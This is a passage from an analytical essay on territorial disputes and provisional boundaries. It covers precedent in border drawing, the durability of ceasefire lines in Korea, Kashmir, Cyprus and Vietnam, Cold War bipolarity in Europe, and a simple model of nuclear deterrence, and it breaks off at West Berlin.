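Minorities near the border could also distort the comparison. A government may claim land because its own people live there, so if old provincial boundaries happened to separate peoples more neatly than new lines did, the settlement pattern would explain why those boundaries drew fewer claims.

The evidence that minorities lead to territorial claims is mixed. *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* (Abramson and Carter, 2016) examines European borders from 1648 to 1789 and the territorial claims that states made after 1815. Its appendix measures shared ethnic groups in four ways. None of the measures changed the main result, and by none of them did shared groups make claims significantly more likely. Hintson and Schultz studied claims across most of the world and found that the risk of a claim nearly doubled when a group in power in one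 country also lived in its neighbour. They relied mostly on data from after 1946, when governments may have been more willing to justify claims by ethnicity. Minorities probably matter in some periods, but the European results suggest that they do not explain why old boundaries matter.

Abramson and Carter's main finding was that territorial claims arose where several competing borders had existed, and that leaders tended to draw their claims along those earlier lines. A new border is therefore safer if it follows an old one, but any other old border can still become the basis of a claim.

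For decades after the Oder–Neisse line was drawn between Germany and Poland, West Germany's official position was that Germany continued to exist within its borders of 31 December 1937 until a peace treaty decided otherwise. Those borders had a definite date and appeared on prewar maps, so politicians who rejected the new line could agree on what to demand. Nobody campaigned seriously for a line halfway between the two.

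### How to classify the lines through Korea and Germany

Carter and Goemans code the lines that divided Korea and Germany as having no precedent, so their theory predicts trouble at both. Korea fits the prediction, since the 38th parallel cut across provinces and North Korea invaded the South within five years. The theory does less well with the 1953 ceasefire line, which also has no administrative history but still holds.

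The German coding looks wrong, because the London Protocol of September 1944 described the western edge of the Soviet zone almost entirely by existing boundaries. The line began on Lübeck Bay, where Schleswig-Holstein met Mecklenburg. It ran south along the western borders of Mecklenburg, the Prussian province of Saxony, Anhalt and Thuringia, then turned east along Bavaria's northern border to Czechoslovakia. The drafters specified the internal boundaries in force after a German decree of June 1941. Parts of the line were older than the German state. Hanover, west of the line, had been a separate kingdom until Prussia annexed it in 1866.

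The German line should be coded as having a precedent, because people on either side of most of it had long paid taxes to different authorities. No earlier state or province had the shape of the Soviet zone, which the drafters put together from several, but the theory concerns only the line. Reclassifying one border would hardly change the results of a study that covers a whole century. It does remove half of the puzzle, though, because a line with a precedent should have caused fewer disputes about where it ran.

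The two German states argued for decades over whether East Germany was a legitimate state, but much less over where the border ran. A joint commission marked nearly all of it in the 1970s. The main exception was a stretch of about 90 kilometres along the Elbe, where West Germany said the border followed the north-eastern bank and East Germany said it ran down the middle of the river.

The same protocol divided Berlin along the boundaries of its existing districts, but following precedent did not keep the peace there. The city became the site of two of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War, which were about access to the city and who had rights there. An agreed line can prevent quarrels over a few kilometres of land, but one side may still want the other to leave altogether.

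### The fear of reopening every border

Governments may also leave a bad border alone because moving it would encourage others to move theirs. Vladimir Putin argued in September 2016 that anyone who wanted to reconsider the results of the Second World War would have to discuss Germany's lost eastern lands and the formerly Polish city of Lviv, not only Kaliningrad (formerly Königsberg). He had annexed Crimea two years earlier, and in 2022 he ordered a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

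Africa is the standard example of this fear. Colonial borders there divided many peoples, but in 1964 African governments resolved to respect the borders they had inherited at independence. The resolution applied *uti possidetis*, the legal principle that new states inherit their former administrative boundaries as international borders.

Hintson and Schultz tested the argument on territorial claims between countries that shared a land border from 1816 to 2001. If governments fear that one claim will set off others, a country should be less likely to claim land from one neighbour when several others could claim land from it. In sub-Saharan Africa, the chance that a state would start a claim against a given neighbour in a given year was about 0.6 per cent. Each additional neighbour was associated with a drop of 0.16 percentage points, or about a quarter. They found a weaker and less consistent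 effect in Asia, and none in Europe or in the Middle East and North Africa.

Their mathematical model helps explain why the effect is so uneven. Suppose A wants land from B, B wants land from C, and C wants land from A. Each holds back because it expects one seizure to set off the others. A's gain would begin at once, and its loss to C one period later. If A stands to gain 3 per period and lose 5, it will hold back as long as it values the next period at least 60 per cent as much as the present one. If it stands to gain 5 and lose 3, it will seize the land however patient it is.

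The argument therefore fails for any state that has much to gain and little to lose. Somalia pressed its claims to the Somali-inhabited parts of neighbouring countries, which had little reason to want Somali land. If B had no claim on C, the arrangement would collapse, because C would have nothing to fear and would move against A whatever A did. Even with all three claims in place, restraint is only one possible outcome, because each government does best by seizing land if it expects the others to do so.

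This fear probably explains only a modest part of why Africa has had so few border disputes. Only about a quarter of the pairs of African neighbours were ever in a closed loop of possible claims like the one between A, B and C. Hintson and Schultz estimate that if those pairs had had disputes as often as the rest, Africa would have had only about three more. Other scholars point out that many African governments struggled to control the land they already had and did not want more.

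The borders may also have been less arbitrary than their reputation suggests. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet dispute the view that Europeans drew them with no regard for local conditions, showing that colonial officials negotiated with African rulers and learned where the frontiers of existing states lay. If some colonial borders followed those frontiers, precedent as well as fear helps explain Africa's stability.

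Latin America's new republics also said they would keep their colonial boundaries, yet more than 80 per cent of borders in the Americas have been disputed at some time, the highest share of any region. Many colonial boundaries had never been clear, so two governments could both promise to respect the old line and still send soldiers or tax collectors into the same valley. Agreeing to keep a boundary was not enough when the two sides could not identify where it ran.

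In *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, Hensel and Frederick find that new territorial claims worldwide became less likely as the norm against taking territory strengthened, and that fewer existing claims ended in conquest. The norm's influence is hard to separate from that of the powerful states that supported it.

The idea that fear of a chain reaction kept the postwar borders in place is hardest to defend in Europe. European states were about as exposed to one another's claims after 1947 as before, but they made far fewer claims. The more exposed states were also no more cautious than the others. Hintson and Schultz attribute the change to pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had reason to stop their allies from reviving old claims.

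## Why some ceasefire lines last and others do not

Negotiators drew a ceasefire line across Korea in 1953 and another across Vietnam in 1954. Each separated a communist north from a south that the United States supported, and ran through a demilitarised zone. The negotiators described both as temporary. The Korean line still divides the country, but the Vietnamese one was gone by 1975.

People often call such lines borders, but a border settles much more.

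| Kind of line | How it comes about | What it settles in law | What it changes on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire line | Armies stop firing where they stand, sometimes without signing anything | Nothing about the land | The shooting stops, but positions may still shift |
| Armistice line | Both sides sign a text, usually with a map | A duty not to cross, while ownership stays open | Troops hold fixed positions and each side governs its own part |
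| Border | States agree on it by treaty or accept it over a long time | Where each state's sovereignty ends | Police and customs officers can replace front-line troops |

India and Pakistan stopped fighting over Kashmir in January 1949, and their officers signed an agreement fixing the line that July. In Cyprus, the two sides have never signed a formal ceasefire agreement, and UN soldiers patrol between the positions the armies held in August 1974.

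### How denying that a line is a border can help it last

Israel's 1949 armistice with Egypt stated that the armistice line was not a political or territorial boundary. India and Pakistan agreed in 1972 to respect the line in Kashmir without prejudice to either side's position. Such disclaimers make a line easier to accept, because a government that claims all the land can sign without giving up its claim.

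A ceasefire agreement may do much of what a border treaty would do. In *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953), the commanders described their terms as "purely military in character", but they also barred everyone, including civilians, from crossing the line without permission from a joint commission. They divided responsibility for civil administration inside the demilitarised zone and promised to help displaced civilians return to whichever side they had lived on before the war.

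The armistice set no end date and stays in force until both sides amend it or a political settlement replaces it. Either side can therefore block the end of an arrangement that both called temporary, and the line stays where it is if they reach no agreement.

### From the 38th parallel to the front line

When the armistice talks began in July 1951, China and North Korea wanted to return to the 38th parallel. The American-led UN Command, fighting alongside South Korea, insisted on using the front line because it would be easier to defend. The parallel was the more obvious line to agree on, but it ignored hills and rivers, and by then UN forces held ground mostly north of it.

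The negotiators in Korea marked the front on a map on 27 November 1951, according to the Unified Command's report to the UN Security Council (1953). They agreed that this line would be final if they signed an armistice within 30 days. Otherwise, they would redraw it to follow the front on the day they signed. A dispute over whether to send prisoners home against their will then delayed the armistice for more than a year. In June 1953 the two sides tentatively agreed on a new line. China and North Korea attacked on the night of 13 July, gained some ground, and had the line redrawn again. The 1951 agreement had given both armies a reason to attack just before the signing.

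The final line is 248 kilometres long and crosses the parallel at an angle. North Korea kept the city of Kaesong, south of the parallel, while South Korea gained a larger area north of it in the east. The South ended up with about 3,900 square kilometres more than it had in 1950.

Korea's 1953 ceasefire line was easier to defend than the 38th parallel, but the American troops behind it probably mattered more. American combat units had left South Korea by the middle of 1949, a year before the North invaded. After the 1953 armistice, American troops stayed, and the United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea that October.

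### The conference at Geneva

The armistice recommended that governments hold a political conference within three months to negotiate the departure of foreign troops and a peaceful settlement for Korea. China and North Korea had insisted on this clause. The conference opened in Geneva on 26 April 1954, nine months after the armistice, with nineteen countries taking part.

The Asan Forum's *The 1954 Geneva Conference on Korea*, which draws on declassified American, Chinese and Soviet documents, shows that the two camps came closer to agreement than their speeches suggested. They nearly agreed that Chinese and UN forces would leave in phases around the time of an election. South Korea dropped its demand that only the North should vote. North Korea wanted equal representation on a commission to prepare the election, but suggested that seats in a national assembly might be allocated by population,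 which would have favoured the South.

The two sides could not agree on who would supervise the Korean election. The United States and its allies insisted on the UN. China and North Korea refused because the UN had fought against them, and they proposed a commission of neutral countries instead. The United States and its allies replied that the neutral commission already monitoring the armistice did not work because China and North Korea obstructed it. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden (1954), called the authority of the UN one of two fundamental issues in the debate.

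The American delegation decided to end the talks while the UN's role was still the main obstacle, because it feared that further concessions from the other side would make the allies look unreasonable. Some allies would have gone on negotiating. On 15 June China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, proposed a closing statement committing everyone to keep trying, but the conference ended without one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still blames American obstruction.

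A deal would have been unlikely even if the United States had not cut the talks short. Any fair national election could have ended one of the two Korean governments. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov had told the Chinese that Kim Il Sung, the North's leader, did not welcome free elections. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, had not approved his own delegation's most generous offer before it was made public.

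American and Chinese officials had each privately prepared ideas for trade and other practical links in case unification failed, but never discussed them with each other. In November 1954 the countries that had fought under the UN Command reported that Geneva had been the conference the armistice called for, and that its failure left the armistice in effect. The General Assembly approved their report by 50 votes to 5, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Because the armistice's recommendation had been carried out, nobody had to call another conference.

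### Who wanted to cross the line in Korea

South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to unify Korea by force and refused to sign the armistice. He could not attack without American help, which the United States would not give. Its defense treaty with South Korea covered an attack on the South but not one by the South, and an American general kept operational control of the South's army. The American guarantee therefore restrained Rhee as well as deterring Kim Il Sung.

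The Unified Command gave up its demand for a ban on new military airfields and asked the sixteen countries with troops in Korea for a joint warning to supplement the armistice's safeguards. The countries declared that if the North attacked again, it would probably be impossible "to confine hostilities within the frontiers of Korea".

Several of the Korean armistice's safeguards soon lapsed. The neutral inspectors left the ports in 1956, and in 1957 the UN Command stopped observing the ban on new types of weapons. The line still held, so those provisions cannot have been essential to it.

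North and South Korean forces face each other across an agreed line and a buffer zone on land, but they have no agreed line in the sea to the west. The armistice left five island groups off the North's coast under the UN Command but drew no boundary through the water around them. The UN Command later drew one, which North Korea disputes. The two navies fought there in 1999 and 2002, and in 2010 the North shelled Yeonpyeong, one of the islands. There has been serious violence along the land line too, especially in the late 1960s, but most of the worst clashes since the 1990s have been at sea. An agreed line and a buffer zone probably prevent some fighting, even if they do not explain why there has been no second Korean war.

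### Five lines compared

| | Korea, 1953 | Green Line, 1949 | Kashmir, 1949 | Cyprus, 1974 | Vietnam, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military balance | Strong armies on both sides | Israel increasingly stronger | India stronger, but Pakistan able to resist | Turkey much stronger | The North stronger once the Americans left |
| Outside guarantor | United States; China for the North | None with troops committed to defend it | None | Turkey for the north | France, then the United States until 1973 |
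| Buffer zone | 4 km wide | Only in places | None | Yes, with UN troops | Up to 10 km wide |
| Population movement | Millions, mostly during the war | About 700,000 Palestinians | Large, mostly in 1947 | About 200,000 | Nearly a million |
| Recognition | None as a border; both states in the UN since 1991 | Widely treated as the edge of Israel's territory | Neither side accepts it as a border | Only Turkey recognises the northern state | None as a border |
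| Outcome | Still in place | Israel crossed it in 1967 | Still in place, with small changes | Still in place | Gone in 1975 |

Israel and its neighbours drew the Green Line in their 1949 armistices, and the name usually refers to the part around the West Bank. A UN force stood between Israel and Egypt from 1956, but it left at Egypt's request in May 1967. War broke out less than three weeks later, and Israel captured the West Bank and other land. The line stopped separating armies after 18 years, and hundreds of thousands of Israelis have since settled beyond it. Yet most governments still use it as the legal line between Israel and the territory it occupies.

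The ceasefire line in Kashmir has hardly moved despite repeated fighting. India and Pakistan fought across it in 1965, then returned to their old positions. After another war in 1971, they made small changes to the line and renamed it the Line of Control. In 1999, Pakistani troops seized heights on the Indian side, and India drove them back without sending ground troops across the line.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and claimed the right to suspend the 1972 agreement on the Line of Control. India launched missile strikes on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and shellfire until a ceasefire on 10 May, but neither took any land. Both have nuclear weapons, but the line survived two wars before either country had tested one.

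Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974 after a coup backed by the military government in Greece, and by the August ceasefire Turkish troops held more than a third of the island. Most Greek Cypriots in the north went south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south went north. The Greek Cypriots want the island reunited but cannot defeat the Turkish army. In 2004, however, about three-quarters of them voted against a UN reunification plan that most Turkish Cypriots supported.

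Vietnam's ceasefire line roughly followed the 17th parallel. *The Final Declarations of the Geneva Conference July 21, 1954* (1954) endorsed the agreements that ended the fighting and set up international supervision. The declaration called for national elections in 1956, but South Vietnam had not accepted it and refused to hold them. The French army, which had signed the ceasefire for the southern side, left in 1956.

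From 1959 North Vietnam backed an armed revolt in the South. It sent men and weapons through neighbouring Laos, so they did not have to cross the demilitarised zone. Korea's line, by contrast, runs from coast to coast, so an army cannot march round it. In 1972 North Vietnam sent tanks across the zone, and American bombing helped to stop them. American troops left in March 1973, and Congress banned further bombing from that August. When the North launched its last offensive in March 1975, the South collapsed in less than two months. Cuts in American aid and mistakes by the South's commanders also contributed to the collapse.

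### Do the terms of a ceasefire matter?

Five famous cases cannot show which terms generally help a ceasefire last. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna took a more systematic approach, examining roughly four dozen ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that war will resume at a given time if peace has lasted until then. The method can include ceasefires that still held when the data ended.

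She found that stronger agreements made peace last longer. The measures that affected its duration included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers, and joint commissions to settle disputes. She argues that such measures give each side more to lose by attacking, let it see what the other is doing, and keep accidents from growing into wars.

Even a moderate reduction in risk would matter over decades. If war has a 5 per cent chance of resuming each year, peace has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Halving the annual risk raises that to about 60 per cent. These figures are only an illustration. With so few wars to compare, the direction of the effects Fortna found is more certain than their size.

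Enemies who are ready for peace might sign better agreements, in which case the agreements themselves would add nothing. To address this, Fortna controlled for how decisively the war ended, how destructive it had been, how strong the two sides were, and other influences on the chances of peace. Fortna's *Peace Time* (2018 edition) also finds that states usually put more effort into agreements where peace is hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison would make strong agreements look less useful than they are. But nobody can directly measure how much two governments want peace, so her controls reduce the problem without removing it.

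Later studies put more weight on how the war ended. In 2005 Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found that ceasefires were more likely to fail if outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop fighting. Their evidence that strong terms help was weaker than Fortna's. Korea fits their argument, because after two years of stalemate both sides knew how little they could gain. Cyprus does not fit it well, since outsiders pressed hard for the ceasefire there and it has lasted. In 2008 Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter studied wars from 1914 to 2001 and found that peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. No victor did this in any of the five cases until North Vietnam conquered the South.

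These studies measure whether war resumes, not whether the ceasefire line moves. Kashmir is a clear failure by their standard because war has resumed there, but its line has lasted for 77 years.

### What the surviving lines have in common

The lines in Korea, Kashmir and Cyprus have lasted because the side that most wanted to move them could not expect to do so without unacceptable losses. The opposing armies did not have to be equal. In Cyprus, the stronger side already had the land it wanted, so its strength protected the line. An outside guarantor was not always necessary either, since Pakistan's own army has been enough to hold most of its side of Kashmir.

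South Vietnam's ceasefire line lost its protection when American forces left, because the South's own army could not replace them. North Vietnamese troops could also go around the line through Laos. The Green Line also lacked adequate protection in 1967, because Jordan could not stop Israel and no outside power fought to defend the line.

The other features do not distinguish the lines that lasted from those that failed. Vietnam's line failed despite having a wider buffer zone than Korea's, while Kashmir's has lasted without one. Nearly a million people moved when Vietnam was divided, but it was still reunited. The three surviving lines have lasted for decades without being generally recognized as borders. Fortna's findings suggest that a buffer zone may reduce the number of clashes, but it could not preserve a line that one side was able and determined to cross.

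### North Korea's undefined border

For decades both Korean governments claimed the whole country, which gave each a reason to regard the armistice line as temporary. In December 2023 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, declared that the two Koreas were hostile states and abandoned unification. North Korea then demolished monuments to unification and cut the roads and railways to the South (Choi, *Peace First*, 2026).

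North Korea's parliament amended the constitution in March 2026, and the government published the new text on 11 November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the amended constitution removes the goal of unification and describes North Korea's territory as bordering South Korea to the south. The new text does not specify where that border runs.

South Korea has moved partway towards the same position. In July 2026 President Lee Jae Myung promised that the two Koreas would respect each other's "systems and sovereignty", and his government now speaks of a peaceful two-state relationship. But the South's constitution still requires it to pursue peaceful unification. In November Lee said he hoped renewed talks would lead to discussions on formally ending the war, according to Daily Maverick's *South Korea’s Lee says hopes reopening talks with North Korea could lead*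 (2026).

The location of the ceasefire line between North and South Korea has become less clear. *North Korea's border fortification raises questions over DMZ buffer role* (Bahk, 2026) reports that only about 250 of the line's original 1,292 markers remain. South Korea and the UN Command use reference lines that differ in places. Since 2024, North Korean soldiers have been laying mines and building fences and roads close to the line. South Korea's military expects them to finish around 2028.

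South Korea counted 17 crossings by North Korean soldiers in all of 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean troops cross MDL more than 20 times in August* (2026). Adding the later monthly figures in The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026) gives a total of about 90 between August and late November 2026. On 21 September mines wounded three South Korean soldiers in the demilitarised zone. South Korea concluded that the mines were North Korean, but the North denied responsibility.

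If each Korean state accepts that the other will continue to exist, both have less reason to start a war to take the whole country. But the new fortifications leave less space between the armies, and the military hotlines are not working, so an accident could be harder to contain. On 2 October South Korea's unification minister proposed talks to agree on where the line runs. Marking it again would not require either side to recognise it as a border, since the commanders had it marked in 1953 without recognising it as one.

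## How two rival blocs kept Europe's borders fixed

After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union were far more powerful than any other state, a distribution of power called bipolarity. Germany and Japan had been defeated, and Britain and France were too weak to match the two leading powers. Europe's borders then hardly changed. Between 1949 and 1990, the only land there that changed hands by force was northern Cyprus, if Cyprus counts as European.

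Nuclear deterrence is a different explanation from bipolarity, though people often confuse them because the same two states had most of the bombs. A world with two dominant powers would be bipolar even if neither had nuclear weapons, whereas a world with ten equal nuclear powers would not be. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1988) treats the number of great powers as part of the structure of international politics and weapons as a feature of individual states.

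### Why two great powers might be safer than five

Waltz's case for bipolarity rests on four premises:

1. No government stands above states, so each has to provide for its own security.
2. When there are only two great powers, each knows who the danger is.
3. Neither depends much on its allies, so an ally cannot drag its leader into a war by threatening to collapse or change sides.
4. Each treats the other's gain as its own loss and cannot leave the response to anyone else, so it reacts quickly to any change.

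If this is true, an aggressor cannot hope that its opponents will fail to unite, as Waltz thinks German leaders hoped before both world wars. Neville Chamberlain could dismiss Czechoslovakia as a faraway country in 1938, but Truman could not do the same with Korea in 1950 because no other state would have resisted the invasion in place of the United States.

The number of powers matters because five can divide into two opposing camps in 15 ways, and two in only one. In a later essay, Waltz (2000) adds that uncertainty about how strong states are multiplies as their number grows, and that it is hard to judge how well coalitions will hold together.

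A single ally's defection also matters less when two powers are much stronger than the rest. If five powers have a strength of 20 each and three face two, the balance is 60 to 40, and one defection from the larger side reverses it. If two great powers have 40 each, and each has five small allies with 2 each, the balance is 50 to 50, and one defection shifts it only to 52 to 48. In 1914, Germany backed Austria-Hungary because losing its main ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, by contrast, the United States could force Britain to abandon the Suez invasion without endangering itself.

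Waltz admits that bipolar rivals tend to overreact. He considers this less dangerous than miscalculation, the typical mistake when there are many powers, because at worst overreaction leads to unnecessary arms spending and perhaps some limited wars. This understates the harm of limited wars, which killed millions of people in Asia.

### The "long peace"

In *The Long Peace*, the historian John Lewis Gaddis (1986) applied this reasoning to the arrangements of 1945. He thought their survival would have astonished, and possibly appalled, the statesmen who made them. He listed 15 crises between 1946 and 1983, from Iran to the shooting down of a Korean airliner, and argued that in almost any other age two such rival blocs would eventually have gone to war.

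Gaddis argues that the postwar order lasted partly because it matched the distribution of military power. The settlement of 1919 had made little effort to accommodate Germany or Soviet Russia, the two states most able to overturn it. The bipolar order was also simple enough for ordinary politicians to run, whereas the alliances of the nineteenth century had needed a statesman as skilled as Bismarck. Gaddis adds that the superpowers were far apart, had no old quarrels over land and hardly needed each other's trade, so they had less to fight about. He also gives a large role to nuclear weapons, along with spy satellites and a gradual loss of revolutionary zeal in Moscow.

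Gaddis borrows a definition of stability under which no state becomes dominant, most states survive and no large war breaks out. Borders could move substantially without violating any of those conditions. Explaining why they stayed fixed requires looking at what the superpowers did when a country near the dividing line tried to change its position.

### Four crises on the Soviet side

At the Yalta conference in February 1945, the American diplomat Charles Bohlen received a letter from his colleague George Kennan proposing that the victors openly divide Europe into spheres of influence and stay out of each other's. Bohlen thought a democracy could not carry out such a policy, as Allison recounts in *The New Spheres of Influence*. Within a decade, however, the United States was behaving much as Kennan had suggested.

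| Crisis | What set it off | Response in the East | Response of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1953 | Strikes over higher work quotas grew into an uprising in hundreds of towns | Soviet tanks suppressed it | Protests and food parcels |
| Hungary, 1956 | A new government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact | The Soviet army overthrew it | Condemnation at the UN and help for refugees |
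| Berlin, 1961 | More than two and a half million people had left East Germany since 1949 | East Germany closed the border and built the Wall, with Soviet approval | Protests and reinforcements for West Berlin |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Communist reformers lifted censorship | The Soviet Union and several allies invaded | Protests and a delay to arms talks |

The first two cases, East Germany and Hungary, are the most telling because President Eisenhower's party had campaigned in 1952 on liberating Eastern Europe. After the East German rising, his administration decided to encourage resistance there, but not mass rebellion in areas under Soviet military control. During the Hungarian crisis, his secretary of state, Dulles, said publicly that Washington did not see the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies, and had the American ambassador point this out to the Soviet leaders.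 He probably meant to make it easier for them to let Hungary go, but he also showed them that they could invade without meeting American troops.

Hungary is a weak test of Western restraint because it bordered no NATO country, and an American army would have had to cross neutral territory to reach it. In Berlin, Western soldiers were a short walk from the 1953 uprising and the building of the Wall in 1961. Czechoslovakia shared a long border with West Germany, which moved an army exercise away from that border in 1968 to avoid giving Moscow a pretext to intervene. Freedman describes Western non-interference, which had been American practice since about 1953, as a precondition for détente, the relaxation of tension that began around 1969.

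The Soviet Union showed similar restraint. Stalin gave the communists in Greece's civil war little help, and in early 1948 he told Yugoslav leaders that the uprising had to end. The United States disciplined its European allies with money and the threat of withdrawing protection, and never had to use military force against them.

These crises expose a tension between Waltz's third and fourth premises. If losing an ally moves the balance only from 50 to 48, it is hard to see why Moscow invaded Hungary to keep one. Gaddis counts tolerance of defections as a strength of the bipolar order, citing Yugoslavia and Albania among his examples. But the Soviet Union had no occupying army in either country when it broke with Moscow, and neither lay between the Soviet Union and Germany. Soviet leaders probably also feared that if one communist government fell to its own people, others would follow. That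 fear was more about the survival of their system than the military balance, so a theory that considers only great powers cannot account for it.

The blocs also kept borders fixed among their own members. Moscow had East Germany accept the Oder–Neisse line in 1950, and Hungary could not press its old claim to Transylvania against Romania, another Soviet ally. The United States had less control over its allies. In 1964 President Johnson prevented a Turkish invasion of Cyprus by warning that NATO might not protect Turkey if the Soviet Union responded, but Turkey invaded ten years later, in a dispute with Greece, another NATO member. This was Europe's only forcible change of territory in the period.

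### Why neither superpower wanted Germany back together

Germany was too large to count as just another ally. Reunited, it would have had nearly 70 million people and more industry than any other European country except the Soviet Union. Each superpower would have liked all of it on its own side and dreaded the reverse. Their conduct in the 1950s suggests roughly these preferences, with 1 as the best outcome:

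| Outcome | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| United and in NATO | 1 | 4 |
| Divided | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| United and neutral | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| United and in the Soviet bloc | 4 | 1 |

Germany stayed divided because any move away from division would have left at least one bloc worse off. In March 1952 Stalin proposed a united, neutral Germany with its own army. The Western governments replied that free elections had to come first, and the two sides reached no agreement. Historians still argue about whether Stalin meant the offer. His sincerity made no difference to the outcome if Washington preferred most of Germany as an ally to all of it as a neutral that might later lean towards Moscow. West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, took the same view.

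Bipolarity does not explain all of this. Britain and France had fought Germany twice in 30 years and would have been wary of German reunification however many great powers there were.

### How Austria got out

Austria started in much the same position as Germany. The same four powers occupied it in 1945, each with its own zone, and shared control of the capital, but they all left in 1955.

The Austrian State Treaty, signed in Vienna on 15 May 1955, restored the country within its borders of 1 January 1938. It forbade any political or economic union with Germany and banned Austria from having nuclear weapons. Austria agreed to pay the Soviet Union, largely in goods and oil, for the oilfields, factories and other German property that the Soviets had seized. Austrian leaders had promised neutrality separately in Moscow in April, and the treaty did not mention it. Parliament declared it on 26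 October, the day after the deadline for foreign troops to leave, in a constitutional law that rules out military alliances and foreign bases.

Both sides could see this as an improvement on the occupation. The West kept a friendly democracy and got the Soviet army out of eastern Austria. The Soviet Union gained a neutral Austria, which together with Switzerland separated NATO's forces in West Germany from those in Italy. It probably also hoped to show West Germans what neutrality could bring them.

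That hope came late, because West Germany joined NATO in the same month. Germany also had two governments by then, and reunification would have abolished at least one of them. Austria had kept a single government throughout. The Soviet Union had set it up in April 1945, the Western powers recognised it that autumn, and the communists won only four of 165 seats in November's election. Under an agreement of 1946, most Austrian laws took effect unless all four occupiers objected, so the Soviet Union alone could not stop the Austrians from governing themselves. In Germany, a single Soviet objection could paralyse the Control Council. Austria, with seven million people, was also too small to change the balance of power between the blocs.

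Austria is evidence against the idea that bipolar rivals never give up ground. If each side had treated every gain for the other as a loss, as Waltz's fourth premise holds, neither could have accepted the Austrian State Treaty of 1955. They were able to accept it by withdrawing their troops together. The treaty confirmed Austria's old borders, so it doesn't contradict the claim that the rivalry kept borders fixed.

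### The same rivalry outside Europe

Gaddis himself asked whether "peace" was the right word for a period with so many devastating limited wars. An essay published by E-International Relations cites Brecher and Wilkenfeld's criticism that he looked only at direct war between the superpowers.

Much of the fighting took place in divided states that each superpower had helped to arm, above all Korea and Vietnam. Elsewhere, clients could change patrons in the middle of a war. The Soviet Union had armed Somalia for years, but in 1977 it switched its support to Ethiopia, until recently an American client, and helped it drive out an invading Somali army.

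These wars fit Waltz's fourth premise quite well, because a rival that notices every loss will intervene in places that would otherwise hardly concern it. But they are a problem for the view that bipolarity fixes borders. There were two superpowers in both cases, so their number cannot explain why the line dividing Germany held and the line dividing Vietnam did not.

In Europe, both superpowers had hundreds of thousands of their own troops facing each other, and by 1949 it was fairly clear which countries belonged to which bloc. In much of Asia and Africa, by contrast, new states were emerging from colonial rule and their alignment was still open. Each superpower could also send weapons and advisers there without its soldiers meeting the other's. Bipolarity seems to have kept borders fixed only where both sides already knew which territory belonged to each and had armies in place to hold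 it.

### One case, and nearly always the bomb

There has been only one modern bipolar period, so we have no other modern case to compare it with. The usual ancient example, Athens and Sparta, doesn't support Waltz, although Greek city-states are a poor guide to the twentieth century. Athens and Sparta fought a 27-year war, which quarrels among their allies helped to start.

The length of the peace after 1945 is only limited evidence that having two rival blocs kept Europe stable. Europe had at least five great powers between 1871 and 1914, and they did not fight one another for those 43 years, slightly longer than the 41 years of peace that Gaddis was writing about. The steadiness of borders after 1945 is more unusual, because Balkan borders changed several times in the earlier period.

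Separating the effects of bipolarity from those of nuclear weapons depends partly on when one thinks bipolarity began. If it began in 1945, the superpowers did not fight during its first four years, when only the United States had the bomb, though both also wanted to recover from the last war. Lebow points out that Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the academic study of power politics, thought bipolarity began in the mid-1950s at the earliest. On that dating, the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons throughout the bipolar period, and the East German rising of 1953 came before it.

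The 1953 rising in East Germany is still useful evidence. The Soviet Union then had few nuclear bombs and little ability to drop them on American cities, yet its army in East Germany was enough to keep the United States out. By 1968 Moscow could destroy the United States, and Washington behaved in much the same way, so one cannot tell from the record whether the Soviet army or Soviet nuclear weapons mattered more. Waltz did not think bipolarity fully explained why the two sides avoided war. They distrusted each other so deeply, he wrote, that one could easily believe some of their crises would have led to war in earlier times, and he used nuclear weapons to explain why they had not.

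## Whether nuclear deterrence kept provisional lines in place

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Waltz thought it kept the superpowers from war. It may also explain why provisional lines lasted, if governments that disliked a line thought no strip of land was worth even a small risk of nuclear war.

### The calculation

Suppose a government could seize land worth V, but would instead lose C if the seizure led to nuclear war. If the chance of escalation is p, the government should seize the land only if (1 − p)V is greater than pC, which means p is below V/(V + C). If C is 100 times V, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

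Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived a similar threshold for a different decision, whether to launch an all-out nuclear attack. Ellsberg, then an economist at the American research institute RAND, used the term "critical risk" for the probability of an American attack above which Soviet leaders would prefer to strike first. He warned that basing vulnerable missiles in Europe could lower this threshold and so make deterrence less reliable, even though the United States would have more weapons.

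A challenger who takes less land may run less risk, but the 1 per cent threshold also falls because the gain is smaller. Taking less land therefore helps only if the risk falls faster than the gain.

| Seizure | Gain | Chance of nuclear war | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the land | 1 | 2% | −1.02 |
| A tenth of it, with a tenth of the risk | 0.1 | 0.2% | −0.10 |
| A tenth of it, with a fortieth of the risk | 0.1 | 0.05% | +0.05 |

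Ten seizures of the last kind would take all the land at a total risk of about 0.5 per cent. The defender therefore has a strong reason to make even the smallest seizure dangerous, for example by stationing soldiers on land they could not hold against a serious attack.

### West Berlin

West Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone, and Soviet forces could have overrun the city and its Western garrison within days.

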